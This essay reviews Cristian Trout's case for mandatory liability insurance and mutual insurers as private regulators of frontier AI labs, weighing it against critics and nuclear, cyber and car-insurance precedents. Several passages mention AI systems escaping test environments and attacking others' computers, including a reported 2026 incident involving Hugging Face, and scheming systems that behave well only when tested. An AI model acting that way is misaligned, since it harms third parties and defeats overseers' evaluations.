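# Cristian Trout on mandatory insurance and insurers as private regulators of AI

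## The liability problem behind the proposal

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder is legally responsible for causing to other people. Motorists, surgeons, airlines and the owners of nuclear power plants carry it. Cristian Trout, a policy researcher, thinks the law should also require it of frontier AI developers ("labs"), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The policies would cover catastrophic accidents, and Trout expects an insurer with billions at stake to watch the labs closely and hold them to safety requirements. Public regulators would still have a role. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout denied that insurance can fully substitute for regulation. He was less cautious in a later essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), where he wrote that society could largely outsource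 the regulation of frontier AI to the market.

Trout has a master's degree in philosophy and held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, according to a short biography, MATS's *Cristian Trout*. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI systems. His main writings on the subject are these:

- Two workshop papers from 2024. The one already named deals with catastrophes that insurers could cover, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) with those they could not.
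- An opinion piece with two of AIUC's co-founders, Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, from when he was a consultant to the company.
- A long article from December 2025, Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which holds most of the theory.
- The January 2026 essay, a plain-language version of the article.
- A July 2026 report with 36 co-authors from insurers, universities and labs, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues' *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Only Trout answers for all of its claims.

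A law that made labs buy insurance could bring AIUC business, so it matters who funded the 2025 article. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit, supported it. AIUC did not pay for it, and Trout finished the research before he joined.

### When the damage exceeds what a lab can pay

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Insurance weakens that reason, because a company whose insurer will pay has less to lose. Economists call this moral hazard, and it's the obvious objection to Trout's idea that mandatory insurance would make AI companies safer.

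Trout replies that the company's reason to take care was often already too weak. Insurance has what he calls a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce harm outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, and he grants that this can happen only where the company's incentives were already distorted. So the case for insuring labs depends on showing that they take too little care under ordinary liability law.

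The textbook distortion is that a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it could owe. The part it could never pay doesn't deter it. Suppose a lab can pay at most $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point would save society an expected $500 million a year, which is more than the measure costs. But the lab can lose only $10 billion, so the measure would save it an expected $50 million a year, and it declines to adopt it.

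Now suppose an insurer covers the whole $100 billion. The premium has to be at least $1 billion a year, and the insurer can afford to take $500 million off it for a lab that adopts the measure, provided the insurer can tell whether the lab has done so. With that discount, the lab adopts the measure, but it would never have bought the policy voluntarily, because the policy covers debts the lab would never have to pay. This is the standard argument for making such insurance compulsory. Trout cites some evidence for it from studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies, which found both that judgment-proof firms took less care and that an insurance requirement improved matters.

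Limited assets complicate the theory by making precautions slightly cheaper, since a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money spent on them to its victims anyway. Trout points out that this hardly matters for rare accidents. In the example, it is worth about $1 million a year to the lab.

A more serious problem is that the policy would be too small. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could offer a single company at most about $20 billion in cover. With that cover on top of its own $10 billion, the hypothetical lab would gain $150 million a year from the measure, which is less than it costs, so the lab would still turn it down. The measure pays for itself only once $40 billion is at stake.

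In 2024 Trout treated the possibility that AI labs are judgment-proof as the main problem. In 2025 he examined the companies' finances to see whether an unexpected $20 billion liability would bankrupt them, and the results surprised him. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, while smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were hard to judge because both were losing money and would have needed more from investors just after a disaster. He concluded that insurance had more to offer on problems other than judgment-proofness.

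Those figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, and such valuations change quickly. Trout expected the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. A high valuation helps a lab raise money, but it is little help in paying for an accident that scares investors away. In the 2026 essay, Trout still warns that a large enough catastrophe or a collapse in investor confidence would leave labs unable to pay what they owed.

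But the $20 billion figure tested how much coverage insurers could supply, and the accidents people fear could be much bigger. Trout mentions the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States roughly $16 trillion. Every lab and every insurer is judgment-proof against a loss that large. The textbook argument therefore works best for smaller labs, since the richest labs can already pay for roughly as much as commercial insurance could cover, and losses too large for them are also too large for commercial insurers.

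### Why a rich lab might still be careless

Trout therefore bases his case on other distortions. The labs are racing for market share, and he thinks this leads them to neglect protection against rare accidents that would mostly hurt outsiders. A lab wins customers by stopping its chatbot from inventing facts, but wins very few by preventing these accidents. Trout calls them "non-product accidents", and his 2025 example was a model that copies itself out of the lab during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Something close to this happened in July 2026. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI agents escaped their closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

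As evidence that labs neglect such dangers, Trout points to press reports of labs rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers' preferences don't establish how much a lab ought to spend. On Trout's own theory, a race can produce either too much or too little safety spending, depending on what the spending earns. The press reports are more direct evidence, but they cover only a handful of cases.

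Safety research also benefits rivals. When one lab pays up front for a discovery, the others can read about it, so each lab has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. This problem is familiar in basic research, and much of AI safety is still basic research. Trout infers a shortfall in safety research from these general features and has not measured it at the labs.

AI labs also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Much of the damage from a careless lab's accident could likewise fall on its competitors. Good intentions wouldn't fully solve this. If five labs each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is about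 23%, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Trout concedes that no AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island had yet tested the argument.

Labs may also expect a bailout. If the government regards them as vital to the economy or to national security, it can't credibly promise to let them fail. Even without a bailout, it would pay for emergency services and relief to victims. Trout is rightly tentative about this last point, since his quick look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that such aid was quite limited. He also notes that a public backlash against the industry after a disaster would make a bailout somewhat less likely.

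Last comes psychology. Founders of technology startups are famously optimistic, and venture capital rewards long shots. Trout adds a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The lab that builds the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. With frequent accidents it would soon learn better, but rare catastrophes give it nothing to learn from. (Insurers lack accident data as well, which Trout admits. His hope is that they would at least be paid to think about the problem.)

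This is a plausible case, built from economic theory and analogies with other industries, though Trout doesn't try to quantify it. He asks readers whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for an accident. His gut feeling is that they wouldn't. That is a fair point against judgment-proofness as the main problem, but it also applies to insurance. If having $20 billion at risk wouldn't change a lab's conduct, the price of a policy may not either, and the insurer would have to impose conditions.

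### Liability for "Critical AI Occurrences"

An insurer can cover only what the policyholder might owe, so Trout's 2024 scheme would first make labs liable to third parties for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A near miss that did modest damage would count. Lawmakers would define these events by criteria such as the sum lost, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (biological weapons, for example) and whether the event hit critical infrastructure. Trout wants liability for these events to be strict, exclusive and limited, as it is in the nuclear industry.

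Strict liability means that victims need not prove the lab was careless. Trout defends it because the lab can usually prevent the accident more cheaply than anyone else, and because it exposes other people to far more danger than they expose it to. The lab would keep only a few defences, such as that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm. Strict liability also makes the law more predictable and reduces legal work. It gives insurers more reason to prevent accidents, since they can't avoid paying by arguing that the lab was careful.

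Exclusive liability places all the legal responsibility on the lab. Without it, victims of a single accident might sue the lab, the cloud provider and the company using the model, and insurers might have to pay out on all of those policies at once. Insurers who fear this offer less coverage. If only the lab can be sued, they know their exposure and can commit more money to covering it.

Trout argues that capping a lab's liability would not invite carelessness, as it might seem to, because bankruptcy already limits what a lab can pay. The invented lab with $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, whatever the law says. A legal cap of $50 billion, with insurance required up to that amount, would put more money at stake. Without any cap, premiums would be prohibitive, and Trout wants to keep them affordable because he expects frontier AI to bring large benefits. He adds that a cap much above $200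 billion would probably lead labs to reduce their activity rather than take more care.

He offers no data for that last claim. The reasoning also depends on a cap well above what the lab could pay by itself, and the example no longer fits the largest companies. By Trout's own account, Alphabet has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. If a company could pay more than $200 billion, a $200 billion cap would protect its shareholders and would not increase what the company stands to lose.

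Another objection is that exclusivity seems to let other careless parties escape liability. If a bank switches off a model's safeguards, or a cloud provider guards the model's files badly, and a catastrophe follows, victims could sue only the lab. Trout and colleagues reply that exclusivity typically limits only whom the victims may sue, and that the lab can generally claim the money back from whoever else was at fault.

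This is a good reply, but it works only if the statute preserves those claims. Preserving them would bring back some of the litigation that exclusivity was meant to remove, though only between companies, and the bank would need insurance against the lab's claims. The reply also doesn't help victims whose losses exceed the cap. For them, Trout's 2024 papers propose government cover for risks that insurers can't bear, and the July 2026 report suggests spreading what a bankrupt lab can't pay across the rest of the industry.

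The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes nearly the opposite approach, in which courts would add punitive damages when a lab causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, so that the lab pays for the risk while it still can. Trout objects that this would be a large and possibly unconstitutional change to American law, that courts would be guessing at the probabilities, and that a lab might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety research. His concern about guessing is reasonable, but any scheme for pricing rare catastrophes, including his own, involves a lot of it.

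### Where American law stands

In late 2026, holding labs liable has influential supporters in Washington. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. On October 9, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

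The requirements of existing law are much less clear. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against harm done by AI agents. Few precedents address how careful a lab has to be, or how to divide the blame between the lab and the customer who instructed the model. Courts are only starting to get suitable cases. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes some of the earliest, which seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Those lawsuits concern harm to users, and they won't settle what a lab owes to other people harmed in a catastrophe.

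California has come closest to answering that question by statute. Its legislature passed a bill that would have made model developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The following year, the state adopted a transparency law that requires large labs to report their safeguards to the government and protects whistleblowers. Trout welcomes the law as a step in the right direction, but it lacks the earlier bill's clearer assignment of liability.

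## How an insurer could influence an AI lab

If the price of a policy won't change how a lab behaves, an insurer can try to influence it by testing its models, setting conditions for coverage, monitoring what it does and refusing to renew the policy. In the 2025 article, Trout built a model of when such efforts leave the public safer than if the lab had no insurance.

### The net regulatory effect

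The model starts from an imaginary world without insurance, where companies are rational and fully informed and courts make them pay for all the harm they do. Each company keeps spending on safety until another dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of harm, which economists call the efficient level of care. In real companies, competition, overconfidence and the hope of a bailout usually push care below that level. Moral hazard from insurance lowers care further, and a higher policy limit allows a bigger drop. The insurer's efforts to protect its own money then push care back up.

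Suppose efficient care is 100 on some scale, and the distortions leave a lab at 60. Buying insurance creates moral hazard, which lowers the lab to 45. If the insurer's efforts then add 30 points, the lab ends at 75, safer than it was without insurance. If they add only 10, it ends at 55, less safe than before. The insurer therefore has a net regulatory effect if it adds more than the 15 points lost to moral hazard, but getting the lab to 100 would also require making up for the original distortions.

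Trout expects insurers to achieve less with ordinary product faults, because customers already punish those and labs are therefore less careless about them. He gives no figures for AI and offers the model only as a way to organise the ideas. Whether a real lab would end up at 75 or 55 depends on how well the insurer's tools work.

### From application to renewal

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the general case for those tools in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They argue that government regulators have no particular advantage in getting the information needed to regulate behaviour and aren't paid for performance, whereas an insurer loses money if it misjudges a customer.

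When a lab applies for a policy, the insurer's underwriters would first ask about its safeguards and management to decide whether to insure it and on what terms. In the July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters also run or require performance evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The report is mainly about businesses that use AI agents, but red-teaming also works on a lab's newest model. In the 2026 essay, Trout points out that testers can red-team a live AI system quite cheaply, which nobody can do to a nuclear plant.

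An insurer could also set conditions of cover. Trout suggests that it could demand defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. For a lab worried about catastrophes, a more relevant condition might be to keep each new model in a sealed environment until it has passed certain tests.

The insurer then sets a premium, ideally a lower one for a safer lab, and usually has the policyholder pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a deductible is really an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on how careful people are.

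During the year, the insurer monitors the policyholder, much as some car insurers record how their customers drive. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could ask AI model providers to help monitor the businesses that use those models. That won't work when the policyholder is the provider. A cloud company could perhaps monitor the provider instead, but several of the biggest cloud companies are also AI labs.

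After an accident, the insurer investigates, and it can refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms. But the scheme is meant to compensate victims, and a refusal would leave them with only what the lab itself could pay. Trout and colleagues propose the milder step of making a structured forensic report a condition of settling a major claim. The insurer could use the findings to revise its tests.

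At renewal, the insurer can raise the price, add conditions or decline to renew. So far, many insurers have chosen not to cover AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal", but a blanket exclusion gives careful companies no advantage over careless ones.

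Insurers can also try to make a whole industry safer. American car insurers set up a research institute in 1959 that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory. Trout and his co-authors say this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, though roads, medicine and traffic law also changed. An insurer covering every major lab would have a similar reason to pay for safety research, because it would gain no matter which lab used the results. Trout admits that insurers don't usually cooperate as the car insurers did.

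### What a safety discount is worth

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6–10% of the policy limit. That is high compared with cyber insurance, which typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, and insurance against faulty technology products and services, which costs 0.3–3%.

At a premium of 8% of coverage, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. A generous 25% discount for excellent safety practices would save a lab $6 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $7.7 million an hour, so the discount would equal roughly 47 minutes of revenue.

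A lab deciding whether to adopt a precaution would compare the discount with the precaution's cost, not with the lab's revenue, and it might spend $4 million to save $6 million. But the precautions that matter most in a race are those that slow a lab down. If postponing a model for a week cost Anthropic 1% of that week's sales, it would lose about $13 million, more than twice the discount.

A larger policy would give the insurer more influence. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year, and the discount would be worth $40 million. But that rate is a guess, because Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering cover somewhere above $500 million.

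The conditions of cover could influence a lab far more than the price. If the law forbids a lab to operate without insurance, a lab that fails a condition could lose its whole business, which matters far more than $6 million. But this threat may be too big to use, because an insurer would hesitate to shut down one of the largest companies in the country over a disputed test, and the government might not let it. If several insurers compete, the lab can also look for one with easier conditions.

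The insurer's own budget is another constraint. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums in claims. On a $24 million annual premium, that leaves roughly $10–14 million for staff, testing, overheads and profit, which wouldn't pay for a large team of AI researchers. A lab would still not be a neglected customer, since industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.

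### Evidence from drivers, polluters and computer security

Trout cites a 2021 car insurance study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, in which American drivers could let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who did became 30% safer still.

This is encouraging evidence for monitoring, at least among drivers who volunteer for it. It is weaker evidence about the net regulatory effect of insurance, because it compares insured drivers with and without monitoring and leaves out any carelessness caused by being insured. Trout also cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's 2004 study of traffic deaths, which found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out insurance.

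Pollution is closer to AI, since the victims are mostly outsiders, but the studies Trout cites disagree about whether insurance helps. For small, frequent pollution, insurance appeared to make companies' environmental performance worse in a 2022 study, and a 2023 study of China's pollution insurance found at best a weak benefit. For oil spills and leaking storage tanks, the studies found that insurance reduced harm. Trout reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

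Trout thinks the pattern supports his view that insurers try harder when a single loss could be large. It may, but the studies also cover different industries and insurance schemes, and those differences could explain the pattern instead. Trout also sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $100 million, and a leaking underground tank rarely causes losses close to that.

Cyber insurance offers the best example of insurers getting a whole market to adopt a safeguard by making it a condition of cover. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, standard. Trout adds that insurers now also agree on requiring software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Two critics of his approach doubt that companies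 suffer fewer break-ins as a result.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who also wrote the critique with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, set out their case in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The hope, much like Trout's, was that insurers would gather data on attacks, find out which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them.

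Schwarcz and Wolff say it didn't happen. Companies kept many incidents quiet, and attackers changed their methods, so old data was a poor guide to new attacks. Insurers did not expect the surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. They also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that when insurers wanted to look more closely, brokers and clients pressured them to keep assessments light.

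Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and spending more on security did little to lower them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, since the systems are more complex and few insurers employ people who understand them. Frontier labs are all in the same industry, so if insurers priced them this way, their premiums would differ almost entirely by revenue.

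Trout and colleagues conceded much of this in their opinion piece, writing that insurers who can't accurately model a technology's risks can't effectively encourage good behaviour. Trout was more hopeful in later replies.

Trout first argues that an insurer can require a precaution even if it can't price it. This is true, and checking whether a lab meets a minimum standard is easier than ranking five labs by safety. But the insurer has to know which precautions work, and Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on that for AI beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. The insurer also has to check that the lab has implemented the precaution properly, which the questionnaires failed to do.

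Trout's second reply is that even crude prices discourage excess. A premium that rises with a company's size or the scale of its deployment makes rapid expansion more expensive, even if it doesn't reward care. At the prices above, though, the effect would be tiny: if a lab's yearly revenue doubled from $68 billion to $136 billion and its premium doubled with it, the lab would pay another $24 million. Deployment is also a poor measure of the risk of the accidents Trout worries about most, because a model can escape during testing, before it has any customers.

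The third reply, continuous testing, is the most promising. Trout says that cyber insurers no longer rely only on annual questionnaires and have started to scan their customers' systems for weaknesses all year round, with help from cloud companies. AI gives them even more reason to do so. According to the July 2026 report, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold between annual questionnaires.

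### Turning test scores into premiums

In the same report, Trout and colleagues propose using performance evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" in place of the accident records that insurers normally use. An insurer could also adjust the premium based on the safeguards built into a system.

Ordinary errors are a simple example of how this might work. Suppose an agent makes a costly mistake in 20 out of 10,000 realistic test tasks. A business that gives it a million tasks a year should expect about 2,000 mistakes, costing $1 million at $500 each. If a rival agent makes only 5 mistakes in the same test, the expected cost is $250,000, so the insurer has a solid reason to charge less for it. Cyber insurers found this kind of comparison hard to make.

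Testing is less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophes. An agent that passes all 10,000 tests could still, at the usual 95% level of confidence, fail about 3 times in 10,000, or 300 times in a million tasks. Even a much larger test would reveal little about a disaster expected once in a hundred million tasks, and the testers might not have thought of that disaster at all. Insurers would have to look for warning signs instead, such as a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard. Scores can rank labs on these signs, but insurers would still have to use judgement to estimate how often the signs lead to an accident.

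Trout expects AI insurers to face less of the cat-and-mouse game that troubled cyber insurers, except from AI systems that scheme against their creators. Such a system might behave well whenever it was being tested.

### Reducing liability without reducing harm

A liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay damages. It can avoid this by preventing accidents or by hiring lawyers to make it harder for victims to win in court, and the second is sometimes cheaper.

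In cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff found that the lawyers whom insurers supplied after a break-in sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use the record in a lawsuit. Trout describes cases in which such lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company. The companies learned less about their own weaknesses, and insurers lost the data they needed to find out which safeguards worked.

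Trout calls this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. It is one of his main reasons for wanting strict liability, under which a lab has less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness. He points to workplace accidents in the United States, where insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers after the law clearly made employers liable in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although this was well after the change in the law, and technology was also improving.

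Strict liability also removes one reason an insurer covering every lab might prefer low safety standards. In ordinary negligence cases, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a safety breakthrough at one lab could make all the others look careless.

A lab's lawyers could still dispute whether its model caused the harm, how large the losses were, or whether the event counted as a Critical AI Occurrence. The lab might also want to hide an embarrassing report from its customers and regulators. Trout therefore also wants disclosure rules, and says that laws requiring companies to report data breaches pushed cyber insurers back towards preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory reporting, but they would put it ahead of liability and add required audits and tests. They doubt that insurers will prevent harm if regulators wait for them to do it.

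### When insurers have a reason to try

Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts go beyond cyber insurance. They think most of what insurers do about risk only limits the moral hazard that insurance created, and they see several obstacles to doing more. When one insurer pays for safety research or persuades the government to tighten a rule, its competitors benefit for free. An insurer that teaches a customer to be safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Strict safety demands annoy customers, and bad advice can get the insurer sued.

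In 2024, Trout claimed that none of these obstacles apply to insurance for rare catastrophes. The losses would be so large that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money, which would end the competition between them. And since the law would require the insurance, customers who found an inspection annoying couldn't drop their coverage.

This argument assumed both a legal requirement and a single pool of insurers, but neither follows from the risk being catastrophic. Without a requirement, insurers can exclude catastrophes from their policies and keep competing to cover other risks. Even a requirement to buy insurance may not produce a pool if the policies are small enough that several companies could each sell them, or if a lab can insure itself through a subsidiary.

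By 2025 Trout had qualified his claim, writing that regulation by insurance can fail and that its success depends on who buys the policy, what it covers, who sells it and how much competition the seller faces. He argued that insurers regulate best when they have a few large customers, clear liability and potential losses too big for them to wait and learn from experience. A requirement that covered many companies for small amounts, and let insurers exclude catastrophes, would achieve little or nothing. In 2024 he had expected a single specialised insurer to emerge almost automatically, but he now thought lawmakers would have to bring this about.

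## The mandate, the mutual and the nuclear model

In the 2025 article, Trout compares two insurance laws that legislators might pass, a weak one and one meant to create a specialised insurer.

| | Worse mandate | Better mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers, and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, including small and frequent product accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
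| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude infrastructure failures, weapons of mass destruction or systemic failures of AI agents |
| Who may sell | Almost any insurer, including one the lab owns | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and none that insures just its parent |

Labs could easily find cover under the worse mandate, because several insurers that specialise in unusual risks would compete to sell it. Uncertainty about AI would push their prices up, and the wish to win customers and collect claims data would push them down. Trout expects these insurers to do a little analysis and then wait to see what claims come in. With many small customers, they would have little reason to study any one closely.

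Insurers would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, catastrophes would still be only one of many items in a $100 million policy. An industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group on catastrophes, and at worst assign them to someone who was already busy.

The richest labs would avoid outside insurers. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive can satisfy a legal requirement, but it shares its parent's incentives, so it would do little about overconfidence or the race for market share. Trout expects the main benefit of this law to be that insurers would start to spell out whether ordinary business policies cover AI.

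The better mandate requires more cover than the market will sell, which Trout sees as an opportunity. Somebody would have to create a new insurer, almost certainly a monopoly, because ordinary insurers would be unwilling to provide the cover and captives would be barred. The new insurer would only price and prevent the catastrophes named in the law. Because it could lose $2 billion on each lab, it would have to start working on prevention before the first claim. Trout suggests that the law could also require it to search systematically for new threats, much as the federal terrorism insurance programme does.

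An insurance mandate could accidentally ban frontier AI if no insurer sells the policy that labs need to operate. Trout calls this outcome a "pyrrhic victory".

For the richest labs, the policy would also add little to victims' compensation, since a company like Alphabet could pay $2 billion without insurance. In Alphabet's case, the mandate would instead give an outsider with money at stake the power to inspect the company and make demands. The insurer would then be acting as a regulator, so the case for using one instead of a public agency has to be that it would regulate better.

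### A mutual, with a threat behind it

Trout would like the new insurer to be a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it. Their premiums go into a common fund that pays their claims, and they get back any surplus. Trout and colleagues trace the idea in America to Benjamin Franklin, who founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. The city's wooden houses stood close together, so one owner's carelessness endangered the neighbours. The mutual improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick.

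In a mutual, the labs would pay for each other's accidents, so a safety technique that one lab shared would save them all money, and each would have a reason to complain about a reckless member. The labs also employ most of the people who understand the technology and could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done with their industry's own bodies.

Trout says that nearly all the best-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals, and even his critics Abraham and Schwarcz are less doubtful about them. The record may make mutuals look slightly better than they are, since companies that manage to set one up already know how to cooperate.

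If the labs won't form a mutual, Trout wants the government to threaten them with a joint underwriting association. This is a pool of insurers, formed with regulators' approval, that covers a risk the ordinary market refuses. The government can force insurers to take part. Premiums would be substantially higher than in a mutual, and the pool would probably spend less on preventing accidents, but Trout still considers it an excellent second best. The threat might work, because most labs would rather form a mutual, where they would pay less and have a say in the rules.

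In the 2025 version of Trout's proposal, the mandate came first, and the labs formed a mutual because the law left them few alternatives. His January 2026 essay reversed the order. Labs would first form a mutual voluntarily, and the government would only have to signal that it wouldn't oppose the idea. Compulsory insurance and a joint underwriting association would come later, if the mutual failed and the market still didn't supply cover.

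The voluntary route is easier politically, but it fits badly with Trout's own explanation of why labs are careless. If the leading lab is the one that most underestimates the danger, it also has the least interest in joining. Labs that didn't join would also benefit from the better reputation of a safer industry.

There is some sign that the labs can work together. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was taking steps on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But working on safety with a competitor is a much smaller commitment than promising to pay for its accidents.

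### How nuclear insurance works

Trout's model is American nuclear power. Insurers wouldn't cover the first commercial reactors until the government pushed them to. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped a plant owner's liability to the public, and victims can now draw compensation from three layers of funding.

A reactor's owner first buys $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors split the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. They pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 covered reactors, so this second layer of coverage is worth $15.0 billion and the two layers together $15.5 billion. In an earlier version of its briefing, it mentioned a possible 5% surcharge,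 which would bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Above that, state and local governments can ask Congress for more disaster relief, but nobody has promised them a particular sum.

If an accident does $2.4 billion of damage, the plant's insurance pays $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors split the remaining $1.9 billion, paying $20 million per reactor even if they did nothing wrong. The blogger Aashish Reddy argues that this gave every operator a stake in how safely the others ran their plants.

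American Nuclear Insurers, which pools money from many insurers, has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover. It has nuclear engineers on staff and regularly inspects the plants. After an inspection, it shares its report and recommendations with the owner and gives the plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which it uses in setting the premium. This is much closer to what Trout wants for AI than cyber insurers' questionnaires are.

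The industry also has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It mainly insures its members' own plants, so it is a weaker precedent for a mutual that pays outsiders. Its members have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself. The institute inspects plants too, and it collects and spreads good practices, though it isn't an insurer.

The institute can be surprisingly forceful. In the 2024 paper on nuclear power, Trout retells a case from Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*. A utility had ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took the exceptional step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Insurance helped indirectly, since the mutual required its members to belong to the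 institute, but the pressure on the two executives came from their board and a public regulator.

### How much credit insurers deserve

Critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, while each plant produces more energy. Trout writes that this happened "in no small part thanks to insurers". He describes what the insurers did but doesn't separate their effect from that of other factors. In the 2024 paper he named other reasons self-regulation had worked in the nuclear industry: peer pressure, a fragile public trust that all the plants shared, and the constant threat of action by regulators.

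The timing also counts against giving insurers most of the credit. They had covered reactors for two decades before the Three Mile Island accident, but the industry founded its institute after it, and Rees's subtitle places the "transformation of nuclear safety" in the same period. If that's right, liability insurance alone hadn't been enough.

Reactor owners also have a reason for caution that labs lack. A meltdown destroys a plant worth billions, so the owner loses heavily even if the neighbours are unharmed. A lab doesn't lose its model when the model escapes and attacks somebody else's computers.

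Trout has some evidence from outside the nuclear industry that monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses. He cites a 2007 study of Swiss housing insurance by Gebhard Kirchgässner. Kirchgässner studied a public monopoly, though, which may have had aims besides profit.

Insurers probably did make nuclear plants safer by sending in engineers and making membership of the institute a condition of cover. But they worked alongside a powerful federal regulator, so the nuclear case is not evidence that insurance would work without one.

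### Could rivals own an insurer together?

On September 22, 2026, Trout returned to the idea of a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, an article with his AIUC colleagues Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. They argue that someone must be responsible for managing the growing risks of frontier AI, and that current liability law won't be enough. They say courts are slow and ill-equipped, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

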